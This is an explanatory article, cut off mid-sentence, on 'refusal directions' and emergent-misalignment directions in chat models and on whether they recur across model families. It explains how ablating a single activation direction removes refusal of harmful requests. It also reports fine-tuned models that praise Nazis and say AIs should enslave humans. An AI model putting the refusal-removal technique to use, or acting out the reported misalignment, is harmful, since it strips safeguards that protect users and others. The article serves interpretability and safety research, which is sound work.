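# Recurring refusal and misalignment directions across language model families

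## What a direction is and what it means for models to share one

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold conversations, and most chat models decline requests that their developers consider harmful. As it runs, the model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which researchers can record and change. Refusal depends heavily on one pattern in those numbers, called the refusal direction. Erasing this pattern makes the model answer requests it would otherwise decline, and adding it makes the model decline harmless ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of thirteen chat models. Other research studies models that become broadly harmful after further training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice. Separately trained models of this sort can end up with similar "misalignment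 directions".

The similar pattern across all these models may come from a shared mechanism or from quite different computations, and much of the evidence fits either explanation. Telling the two apart takes some vocabulary and a little linear algebra.

### Directions in the residual stream

The models in question are transformers, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token on its own. Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that for token $i$ at layer $l$

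$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts this sum into probabilities for the next token. Anything an early layer computes can reach later layers only through the stream, so it is a natural place to look for a quantity that represents whether a request calls for a refusal.

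The value of the residual stream at a given token and layer is an activation, a vector with $d$ entries, where $d$ is the model's width (often around 4,096). A direction is a unit vector $\hat{r}$ in the same space. The projection of an activation $x$ onto it is the number $\hat{r}^\top x$, which measures how far $x$ extends in that direction.

The usual method of finding a direction is simple. Run the model on two contrasting sets of examples, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

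$$r = \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{t \in D_1} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{t \in D_2} x(t), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\|r\|}.$$

For the refusal direction, $D_1$ holds harmful instructions and $D_2$ holds harmless ones. For a misalignment direction, the contrast is between misaligned and aligned responses, or between a misaligned model and the original. The difference in means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the harmful instructions are also longer or blunter than the harmless ones, the vector will reflect length and bluntness too.

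Some research on misalignment uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

### How similar is similar?

The standard measure of agreement between two directions is their cosine similarity,

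$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 at a width of 4,096. At that width a cosine of 0.05 is already more than three standard deviations from chance, as *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out.

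The simple formula for the chance level, one over the square root of the model's width, gives a value so small that almost any measured cosine looks large beside it. That value is often too low, because activations are concentrated in some of the available dimensions. Two directions computed from activations can therefore overlap more than random vectors would, even if they concern unrelated things. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) allows for this by weighting its random baseline with the model's real activations. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared directions from separately fine-tuned copies of one model with a width of 5,120. The formula gives a chance level of 0.014 for that width, but Nadaf measured 0.11, about eight times as high.

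A cosine also needs an upper reference point. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion directions in a speech model, built each direction twice, once from each half of a group of ten speakers. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, and the directions for "angry" and "surprise" had a cosine of 0.60. Although 0.60 is far above the chance level near zero, it is so close to 0.65 that it mostly shows how poorly the measurement separates the two emotions. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers to build both directions. A shared set of prompts could inflate the similarity between misalignment directions in the same way.

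### Ablation, steering and control directions

A projection that differs between harmful and harmless prompts may still be a by-product that nothing later in the model uses. To find out, researchers intervene on the activation while the model runs. Ablation removes the component along the direction,

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x,$$

and tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction, $x' = x + \alpha \hat{r}$, and tests whether a push that way changes the behaviour. A refusal direction has to pass both tests: less refusal when it is gone, more when it is added.

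Steering a model hard enough in any direction disturbs it, and that alone can stop the behavior a researcher is counting. Researchers therefore need control directions, which are random or unrelated vectors of the same size. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models toward "unknown" on factual questions that the models had been answering wrongly and inconsistently. The share of "I don't know" answers rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect on neutral text raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the increase, but not all of it, was specific to the "unknown" direction.

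In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) uses a stricter test, which compares the vector under test with a random vector, a vector at right angles to it, and a vector from the wrong layer or the wrong model. Syed calls an effect specific only if every control produces less than half as large an effect. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, but having such a rule is much better than having none.

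The best direction for detecting a behaviour may not be the best for controlling it. Sadeghi and Becker computed a range of directions between the difference in means and a vector that also corrects for how much the examples vary within each set. The corrected vectors were far better detectors. For truthfulness, however, the best detector shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did when side effects were held equal. So a direction that reliably detects a behaviour in many models may still control it only weakly.

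### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Many experiments on misalignment do it with low-rank adapters (LoRA). The researcher freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes $(W + BA)x$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Because $W$ doesn't change, turning the adapter off restores the original model. Syed gets a misalignment direction by running the same prompts with the adapter on and off and subtracting the average activations.

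Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of example can change its behavior on unrelated tasks, as Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no comment on it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But its answers to harmless questions unrelated to code also included claims that AIs should enslave humans, illegal advice and praise for Nazi ideology. They first reported this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in February 2025. Fine-tuning on number sequences instead of code produced some of the same effect. GPT-4o had generated the sequences under an instruction to be evil, which was then deleted from the training data.

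Betley and colleagues measured it by asking the model eight open-ended questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, and having a separate GPT-4o score each answer for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. However, the eight questions were a selection, and the rate was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Nadaf cites the gap between the two rates as a reason never to quote a rate without its question set.

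In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user openly asked for it, for instance for educational purposes. The code is nearly the same with or without that request, but the apparent intent differs, so Betley and colleagues suspect that the assistant's perceived intent drives the generalisation. However, when Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the educational versions gave misaligned answers more often (4.5 to 8.0% of the time) than the insecure-code versions (1.8 to 5.2%). A finer measure, based on the probabilities of fixed answers, did show the expected difference at the first training step. With rates this low, the judged result is only weak evidence against the GPT-4o finding, but it suggests that conclusions from one model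 may not apply to another.

Betley and colleagues also compared their insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" one, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken model complied but was not broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code model was broadly misaligned but still mostly refused explicit harmful requests. Refusal and misalignment are therefore different behaviours, so a link between their directions would be an empirical finding. One hypothesis in the same paper is that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour across models, so training that strengthens one such feature leads to many kinds of harmful behaviour. To study this, researchers now deliberately fine-tune models to be misaligned and call them "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology.

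### Why raw vectors from different families cannot be compared

Two fine-tunes of one model start from the same weights, so each coordinate of the residual stream plays much the same role in both, and cosine similarity is a meaningful way to compare their directions. Models from different families (lines of models from one developer with a shared design and training lineage, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma) don't share starting weights, so their coordinates need not correspond. Their residual streams also often differ in width, and cosine similarity is undefined between a vector with 4,096 entries and one with 5,120.

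Equal widths would not solve the problem, because the coordinates themselves are close to arbitrary. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024), a paper on compressing models, proves this. Many transformers rescale the residual stream vector by its length between components, and rotation doesn't change that length. We can therefore rotate the embeddings and every component's output by any rotation $Q$, build the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from the stream, and get a network with exactly the same output as the original for every input. But the refusal direction changes from $\hat{r}$ to $Q\hat{r}$, and for a randomly chosen $Q$ the cosine between the two will be about zero, even though the networks behave identically.

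Some transformers also subtract the average of the coordinates, which gives one direction a special status, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some individual coordinates stand out in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. The coordinates of one model are therefore not fully arbitrary, but this gives no reason to think that a given coordinate does the same job in Llama as in Gemma.

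*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open research model, that differ only in their random starting point. For pairs of copies, McCann fitted the rotation that best maps one copy's activations onto the other's. The fitted rotations' distance from "no rotation" averaged 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a completely random rotation at this width. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the activations at most of another copy's internal layers worse than guessing the average activation would. With the fitted rotation, it recovered 85 to 99% of the variance. Steering vectors moved across without the rotation changed the other copies' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the source model's, so a large effect does not by itself show that a vector is having the right effect.

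Even after rotation, the activity of matching features in two separately trained copies correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average, so a good deal of difference remains that no rotation removes. This supports a weaker claim than McCann's conclusion that separately trained models compute the same function in rotated coordinates. Still, nine models of one design need a translation before anyone can compare their vectors, so models from different families certainly do too.

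### Four claims about recurrence

"The same direction recurs across models" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

1. The same procedure finds a working direction in each model. Here the researcher computes a fresh difference in means for every model and tests each vector only in the model it came from. No vector crosses from one model to another, so the arbitrary coordinates do no harm. The thirteen-model result of Arditi and colleagues is of this kind. It leaves open whether the thirteen vectors have anything to do with each other.

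2. Different fine-tunes of one model yield nearly the same vector. This is a claim about cosines, and it makes sense because the fine-tunes share their coordinates. Studies of convergence between misaligned fine-tunes make it. The shared starting point is also the obvious alternative explanation for the agreement, since the direction may have been in the model before anyone fine-tuned it.

3. A vector mapped into another family works there better than controls do. To test this, researchers run both models on the same texts, fit a linear map from the activations of one to those of the other, and send the direction through the map. The comparison with controls is essential. In the experiments of Syed, half of the mapped directions cut the unwanted behaviour substantially, but random or perpendicular vectors did about as well.

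4. Corresponding components compute the direction. The components are attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) and MLPs. A researcher has to show which of them write to the direction and what they read in order to do so, and then show that matching parts of the second model do the same job.

None of the first three claims implies the fourth, nor does similar behaviour. In a separate experiment, McCann trained five tiny transformers to check whether brackets match, and aligned the components of four of them with those of the fifth. Three of the four then produced almost exactly the same outputs as the fifth. But the effect of removing a component from the fifth model only loosely predicted the effect of removing its counterpart, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. Imperfect matching of the components may explain some of that shortfall, but near-identical outputs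 were not enough to determine what each component contributed.

Models have a common readout if a similar linear quantity can be used to detect or control a behaviour in each of them, whatever computation lies behind it. They have a common mechanism if the same computation, in corresponding parts of each model, produces the behaviour. Evidence for the first three claims is evidence for a common readout, and only the fourth claim amounts to a common mechanism.

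### An illustration: two rules, one refusal axis

Suppose two toy models each have a residual stream with three coordinates. The first coordinate is 1 if the prompt names a dangerous object and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the prompt expresses a wish to hurt someone and 0 otherwise. The third starts at 0, and the model refuses if that coordinate ends above 2.

Model A adds 4 to the third coordinate whenever the first, which represents topic, is 1. Model B adds 4 whenever the second, which represents intent, is 1. A researcher who doesn't know these rules collects harmful prompts, all of which name a dangerous object and express a wish to hurt someone, and harmless prompts, which do neither. In both models, every harmful prompt ends at (1, 1, 4) and every harmless one at (0, 0, 0). The difference in means is therefore (1, 1, 4) in both, and the cosine between the two models' directions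 is exactly 1.

| Test | Model A (topic) | Model B (intent) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, no intervention | (1, 1, 4), refuses | (1, 1, 4), refuses |
| Harmful prompt, direction ablated | (0, 0, 0), answers | (0, 0, 0), answers |
| Harmless prompt, (1, 1, 4) added | (1, 1, 4), refuses | (1, 1, 4), refuses |
| Harmful prompt, control direction (1, −1, 0) ablated | (1, 1, 4), refuses | (1, 1, 4), refuses |
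| Prompt that names a dangerous object without ill intent | (1, 0, 4), refuses | (1, 0, 0), answers |
| Harmful prompt, first coordinate set to 0 before the rule runs | (0, 1, 0), answers | (0, 1, 4), refuses |

The first four rows are the standard tests, and the models pass them identically, including the control. More prompts of the same two kinds, or a finer measurement of the direction, would not distinguish the rules. The rules give different results only in the last two rows. One uses a prompt whose topic and intent conflict, and the other intervenes on what the rule reads, not on what it writes.

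The second of these is much harder in a real model than in the table. The researcher does not know in advance which candidate rules to compare, the inputs to the rule are not in labelled coordinates, and dozens of attention heads and MLPs may each contribute a little to the final sum. Prompts that separate topic from intent are easier to write, but they help only if someone has already thought of that distinction.

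## One refusal direction in each of thirteen chat models

Before finding the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues looked for a "refusal circuit", the particular attention heads and neurons that make a model refuse. They found a rough outline of one but learned little from it, as they explain in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 post that first announced their result. So they asked a simpler question, whether a single quantity in the residual stream controls refusal, however the model computes it. Their full paper, published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, reports that one does in thirteen models.

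### How the procedure picks a direction

Arditi and colleagues ran the same procedure on thirteen chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models come from five families: Qwen (four models), Yi (two), Gemma (two), Llama-2 (three) and Llama-3 (two).

They started with 128 harmful instructions from public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction set, and kept another 32 of each for validation. They then dropped harmful instructions that the model would have answered and harmless ones that it would have refused. To check this without generating whole answers, they looked at the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. Refusals tend to open in the same way: with "I" (as in "I cannot") in all five families, and also with "As" (as in "As an AI") in Qwen. If $P$ is the total probability of those openings, the score is

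$$\log\frac{P}{1-P},$$

which is positive when the model is more likely than not to open that way.

In a chat model's input, a few fixed template tokens follow the user's message to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Activations at these tokens can reflect the whole instruction, and they are easy to compare because the tokens are the same for every prompt. Each template token at each layer gives one candidate refusal direction, which is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens, which makes 160 candidates.

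Arditi and colleagues use validation prompts to choose among the candidates. They ablate each candidate and record the first-token refusal score on harmful prompts, then add it and record the score on harmless prompts. To measure side effects, they check how much ablation changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They select the candidate whose ablation lowers the refusal score most, provided that adding it pushes the score on harmless prompts above zero, the KL divergence stays below 0.1, and the layer lies in the first 80% of the network. They exclude later layers because a vector near the output could stop refusals merely by making the word "I" hard to produce.

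In the smallest model of each family, the procedure picked these places:

| Model | Selected layer | Selected template token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | last |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | fifth from last |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | second from last |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | last |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | fifth from last |

### The two tests

For the ablation test, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with ten categories of harm. They ablated the chosen direction at every layer and every token. For the addition test, they used 100 harmless Alpaca instructions and added the vector at every token, but only at the layer it came from. They added it at full length, which equals the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts.

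Both tests worked in all thirteen models. In Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the share of harmful requests refused from 95% to 1%.

That refusal rate comes from matching stock phrases. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so the method can miss refusals that are worded differently and counts garbled or evasive answers as compliance. In an example from the original post, a steered Gemma 7B was asked why gamification matters in education and replied that it "is not appropriate for educational purposes" and could be addictive. This refusal contains no apology and no mention of being an AI.

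For the harmful requests, Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, also judged whether each answer was safe. Under ablation, the share of safe answers from Llama-3 8B fell from 97% to 15%. Phrase matching counted only 1% of the answers as refusals, so at least 14 of the 100 answers contained no stock refusal but were still judged safe. Phrase matching therefore overstates the effect somewhat, but general damage to the model can't easily explain 85 unsafe answers, since a badly damaged model would produce nonsense. The addition test relied on phrase matching alone, but this matters less there because a model that had merely been disturbed would be unlikely to produce polite refusals.

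### What recurred

The same procedure found a refusal direction in all thirteen models, but it produced a separate vector for each, taken from that model's own layer and template token. These results don't show whether the Gemma vector corresponds to the Llama vector, which is a question for later experiments on transferring directions between model families.

The selected token position can change even between versions of one model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied the same selection procedure to Llama-3.1 8B before chat training, after the first stage of that training, and in its final form. The selected layer was 11 each time, but the template token was the fourth from last, then the second from last, then the last. Neighbouring candidates may be almost equally good, so small differences could change which one is selected.

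The procedure also chose each model's direction for its effect. The 100 test requests played no part in the selection, so this is not overfitting. But "thirteen out of thirteen" means that in each model, at least one of a hundred or so candidate vectors switches refusal off and on with few side effects. Arditi and colleagues describe their method as an existence proof and do not claim that it finds the best direction.

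I think the vectors' two-way effect is more than a product of the selection rule, even though that rule requires them to pass both tests. In the original post, an earlier version of the work, the authors selected the vector only for its effect when ablated, and adding it still caused refusals.

Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later commented under the post that he had already considered it standard wisdom that most concepts are single directions. If that is right, the procedure should succeed in most chat models whether or not they compute refusal in the same way, so thirteen successes are only weak evidence of a common mechanism.

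All thirteen models answer directly, so the result may not fully describe models that reason at length before answering. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) extracted a refusal direction from one such reasoning model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, and found that changing the model's reasoning could change whether it refused. The model refused all seven harmless requests when it was given reasoning in favor of refusing. With reasoning in favor of complying, it answered six of ten harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

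### "Necessary and sufficient" and "mediated by"

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Each word fits the experiments in a limited sense.

Ablation shows that refusal depends on the direction, but it doesn't show that this is the only such direction. If a model refuses only when two separate signals are present, removing either one will stop the refusal. Later studies found several refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

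Ablating a single direction involves many changes to the model's activations. Arditi and colleagues ablate it at every token, twice in each layer, once after attention and once after the MLP. For a 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model, this sets 3,200 projections to zero, all along the same direction but at different tokens and stages of the computation.

Addition has a similar complication, because the vector is a difference measured at one template token but the test adds it at every token, including places where a natural harmful prompt may have no such component. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) argue that this kind of steering shows that a direction can control behavior, which is weaker evidence than it seems because a large enough intervention can trigger computations the model does not ordinarily use. They propose copying a value that occurs naturally on one prompt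 into a matched prompt, and then doing the reverse. When they tested their own refusal direction at one token, copying the value from a refused prompt into an answered one was enough to cause refusal, but the reverse reduced refusal only weakly.

In that experiment, the natural value at one token was nearly sufficient but far from necessary. This is probably because other tokens or components carry the same information, so changing one copy leaves the rest in place, while ablation everywhere removes them all.

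"Mediated by" is a causal claim that harmful content in the prompt affects refusal through the direction. When the projection is held at zero, harmful prompts no longer produce refusals, which is reasonable evidence for this claim, at least for the kinds of prompt tested. But the experiment doesn't identify the steps that lead from the prompt to the direction, or from the direction to the refusal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example of this limit in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that a successful intervention on activations supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism.

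The name "refusal direction" is a convenient label. After filtering, the model refuses every harmful prompt in the contrast and answers every harmless one, so the difference in means cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might represent harm, danger or something with no human name.

### What writes to the direction

Ablating the refusal direction at every layer is so effective because it removes everything written along that direction, whichever components wrote it. For the same reason, the result doesn't show where the signal came from. Suppose a single attention head at layer 10 writes the entire signal in one model, while a hundred heads and several MLPs each write a small part of it in another. Ablation would remove the signal in both, and their refusal rates could be identical.

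To find the source of the direction, a researcher has to measure what each component adds along it. Arditi and colleagues did some of this in Qwen 1.8B, where they identified the eight attention heads that contribute most. They did not identify corresponding heads in the other twelve models, and they wrote in the original post that they did not fully understand how the model computes the direction from harmful text or turns it into a refusal.

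Reblitz-Richardson analyzed refusal in more detail in OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that it depends on many components. The strongest head accounts for 11.7% of the attention heads' refusal-specific contribution and the top ten for 45%, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. The MLPs supply another 38% of what the model writes at the point of decision. This may explain why the search for a compact circuit yielded so little, although OLMo-3 was not among the original thirteen models.

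In the same study, Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal responds to by copying activations between matched requests. Copying only the part that carries moral content reproduced 85% of the full effect on refusal in Llama-3.1 8B but only 24% in OLMo-3, where refusal responded mainly to a narrower signal of harm. This looks like a real instance of the toy example of topic and intent, because both models have a refusal direction but different information feeds into it. The evidence is thin, since it rests on a few dozen pairs of requests and on a choice of layer in Llama. But it shows that the difference can be measured and that the standard ablation and addition tests would not have detected it.

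### Why thirteen models might agree anyway

Some of the agreement across models is due to the experiment's design. All thirteen vectors come from the same pools of clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts. Any model trained to treat the two groups differently must represent the contrast between them strongly, and a difference in means will find it.

Training methods might also explain why each model has a single refusal direction. Qwen and Yi were aligned by fine-tuning on example answers, while Gemma and the Llama models also went through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers. The direction appeared in both groups, so neither method alone explains it. But both methods teach the model to give one kind of response to a wide range of harmful requests, and a single internal signal is an efficient way to do that.

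Shared data could also matter, because developers draw on much of the same web text, which since late 2022 has included refusals written by other chatbots. Arditi and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction also separates harmful from harmless prompts in the corresponding base model, the version before chat training. This suggests that chat training builds on something already present, though showing that a direction separates prompts is weaker evidence than showing that it controls refusal. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction in the base model and found that its cosine with the chat model's direction was only 0.155. That is about twice the level expected from unrelated directions with similar statistics, so the chat model inherits a little of its refusal direction from the base model.

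The most specific explanation is that most refusals begin with the same few words. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) shows how this could produce a dominant direction. When training raises the probability of a first word, it pushes the model's final activation towards that word's output vector. If every refusal starts with "I", training on thousands of unrelated harmful prompts pushes activations in largely the same direction. Labunets fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2 1B on the same prompts, but with different amounts of variety in how the refusals began. With more variety, the refusal activations spread over more dimensions, and removing a single direction had less effect.

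This finding comes from one small model, but it is directly relevant to the thirteen chat models. Their refusals share an opening, and the selection procedure scores candidate directions by the probability of that opening. Each model could therefore learn its own strong refusal direction from similar training text, even if the components that produce it differ between models. Shared wording probably does not fully explain the results, though, because the selected vectors come from well before the final layers, and the steered Gemma 7B that objected to gamification did not begin its answer with "I".

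## Different kinds of refusal, different directions, one effect

Chat models also decline requests for reasons besides danger. The user may ask for something the model cannot do, such as transcribing a recording, or the request may lack necessary information. Arditi and colleagues derived all thirteen of their vectors from plainly harmful prompts, so the vectors don't show whether a model uses the same direction when it refuses for other reasons. Researchers can study this by comparing directions within a single model, where cosines between them are meaningful.

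Joad, Hawasly and colleagues made the widest comparison of this kind in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They assembled eleven sets of prompts from four public benchmarks. Six sets concern safety and content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests beyond the model's abilities, one with tasks it doesn't support and the other with "humanizing" questions that treat it as a person. Another two contain requests too incomplete or indeterminate to answer. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For each set, they computed a difference in means between 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. They tested the resulting directions in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

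### How far the directions differ

Joad and colleagues give cosines only for Gemma, where two directions from different sets typically have a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6. The cosine reaches 0.92 for the hate speech and help with crimes directions, but it is −0.06 for the XSTest and incomplete requests directions, which makes them almost perpendicular. The directions form two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing abilities and missing information. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same set had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99.

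Much of the typical cosine of about 0.5 may come from the design of the experiment, because ten of the eleven sets share one pool of harmless prompts. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the mean activations of two refusal sets and $b$ is the mean of the shared pool, the two directions are $m_1 - b$ and $m_2 - b$. If the three means are equally far apart, the refusal sets resemble each other no more than they resemble the harmless prompts. The means then form an equilateral triangle, so the cosine between the two directions is still $\cos 60^\circ = 0.5$.

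The harmless pool also comes from a single benchmark, WildGuardMix, while most of the refusal prompts come from others. A direction may therefore capture differences in style between benchmarks, and the cosines suggest that it does. Only two safety-related sets, WildGuardMix and XSTest, take their refusal prompts and harmless prompts from the same benchmark. Their cosines with the four sets on missing abilities or information run from −0.06 to 0.31, compared with 0.33 to 0.72 for the other five safety sets. The different kinds of refusal are therefore probably further apart than the typical figure suggests.

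### One effect when added

Joad and colleagues tested the directions on 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse and half of which were harmless. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Adding any of the eleven directions to Gemma's activations made it refuse 92 to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

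At these strengths the model refuses nearly everything, so any directions that work at all will look alike. Moderate strengths are more informative. With the crime direction at a strength of 30, Gemma refused 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. With the humanizing direction, the rates were 95% and 38% at the same strength, and 100% and 66% at a strength of 60. Some directions need a higher strength than others, but most lead to roughly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

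A common readout would explain this. Suppose the later layers decide whether to refuse from one linear quantity, the projection of the activation $x$ onto some unit vector $w$. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $d_i$ changes that quantity by

$$w^\top(x + \alpha d_i) - w^\top x = \alpha\, w^\top d_i.$$

Any direction with a positive component along $w$ will raise refusal, though one with a smaller component needs a larger $\alpha$. Two directions can each have a cosine of 0.71 with $w$ but only 0.5 with each other, if their components orthogonal to $w$ are also orthogonal to each other. Distinct directions can therefore have the same effect. Each direction might instead start a separate refusal process. Steering can't rule that out, but the matching trade-offs would then need another explanation.

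The part of each direction that doesn't lie along $w$ seems to affect the stated reason for refusing. In a sample of 25 prompts, Gemma always cited its limits as an AI when steered along the humanizing direction. When it was steered along the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its replies treated the request as unclear. Gemma even responded to a question about stealing from an old lady by saying it was unclear what the user meant. The pattern is less consistent in Llama, where steering along the humanizing direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

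These differences might come from the subject matter of the prompts. To check, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the subject the same, then rebuilt the directions. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited those limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites moved the count by seven at most, two in the wrong direction. A direction can evidently represent a reason for refusing separately from a topic, but the evidence is strong in only one of the six cases.

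### What remains after ablation

Although many directions can cause refusal, the model may not depend on any one of them. Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety prompts and then tested Gemma on 47 prompts from each set, all of which it had refused before. Gemma still refused 0 to 15% of the prompts in the safety-related sets and 34 to 45% in the four sets about missing abilities or information. Most of the refusal rates for Llama and Qwen on those four sets were also about 30 to 50%, but those models received the prompts that Gemma had refused, so their rates don't measure a drop.

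The safety direction thus contributes to other kinds of refusal but doesn't account for all of them. This is evidence against the idea that every refusal depends on this one direction, but weaker evidence against a single readout, because the measured direction may only approximate $w$. In the example with cosines of 0.71, ablating one direction removes only half of the other's component along $w$, which might leave enough to cause some refusals.

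In Gemma, ablating any of the four directions for missing abilities or information stopped less than 5% of refusals on those same four prompt sets, although adding any of them made the model refuse almost everything. Each direction is therefore enough to cause refusal, but the model hardly needs it to refuse. The results also depend heavily on which prompts are used to find the direction. Ablating the direction from the WildGuardMix set stopped 2% of Gemma's refusals on a mixed test, while ablating another direction built from the same benchmark stopped 76%. A failed ablation may only mean that the researcher measured a poor direction, so it is weak evidence that two kinds of refusal are separate.

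Joad and colleagues also built directions from a mixture of all eleven sets and concluded that the different kinds of refusal share a substantial component. They report in their main results that the mixture stopped 81% of Gemma's refusals, but according to their appendix, that figure comes from the best of several more selective mixtures, and five evenly mixed directions stopped 46% on average. That is still well above the 0 to 14% that the eleven separate directions stopped in Gemma, so a weaker version of the conclusion holds.

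### Shared features and specialised ones

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features at each of three layers in Gemma to see what the directions have in common. For each of the eleven sets, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones. They describe a core of features that appear in the top thousand for every set, and a tail that appear for only one or a few. The tail includes features for requests to draw pictures or transcribe audio.

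They put the core at about 880 features per layer, but their tables show it must be smaller. The features common to all eleven sets can't outnumber those common to any two of them, and the smallest overlap between two sets is 787, 767 or 731, depending on the layer. The overlap is still large, but some of it may be an artefact. Few features are active at any one token, so a list of a thousand probably includes many that barely separate refused prompts from answered ones. The shared pool of harmless prompts also makes the lists more alike.

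Steering is a better test of whether these features matter, and it requires far fewer of them. In Gemma, adding the average direction of each set's top ten features raised refusal and over-refusal together, as the original directions had, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. The features' labels are less reliable. One shared feature seemed to represent hate speech and defamation when the annotating model was given examples from all the benchmarks, but requests for unsupported media when it was given examples from a set about missing abilities.

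### Cones of refusal directions

All these directions begin as averages over prompts that a researcher has chosen. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by their effects. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the same kind of optimisation that trains neural networks. They wanted a vector that passes both the addition and the ablation test, with few side effects on harmless prompts.

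They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. Given $N$ unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another, the region is a cone,

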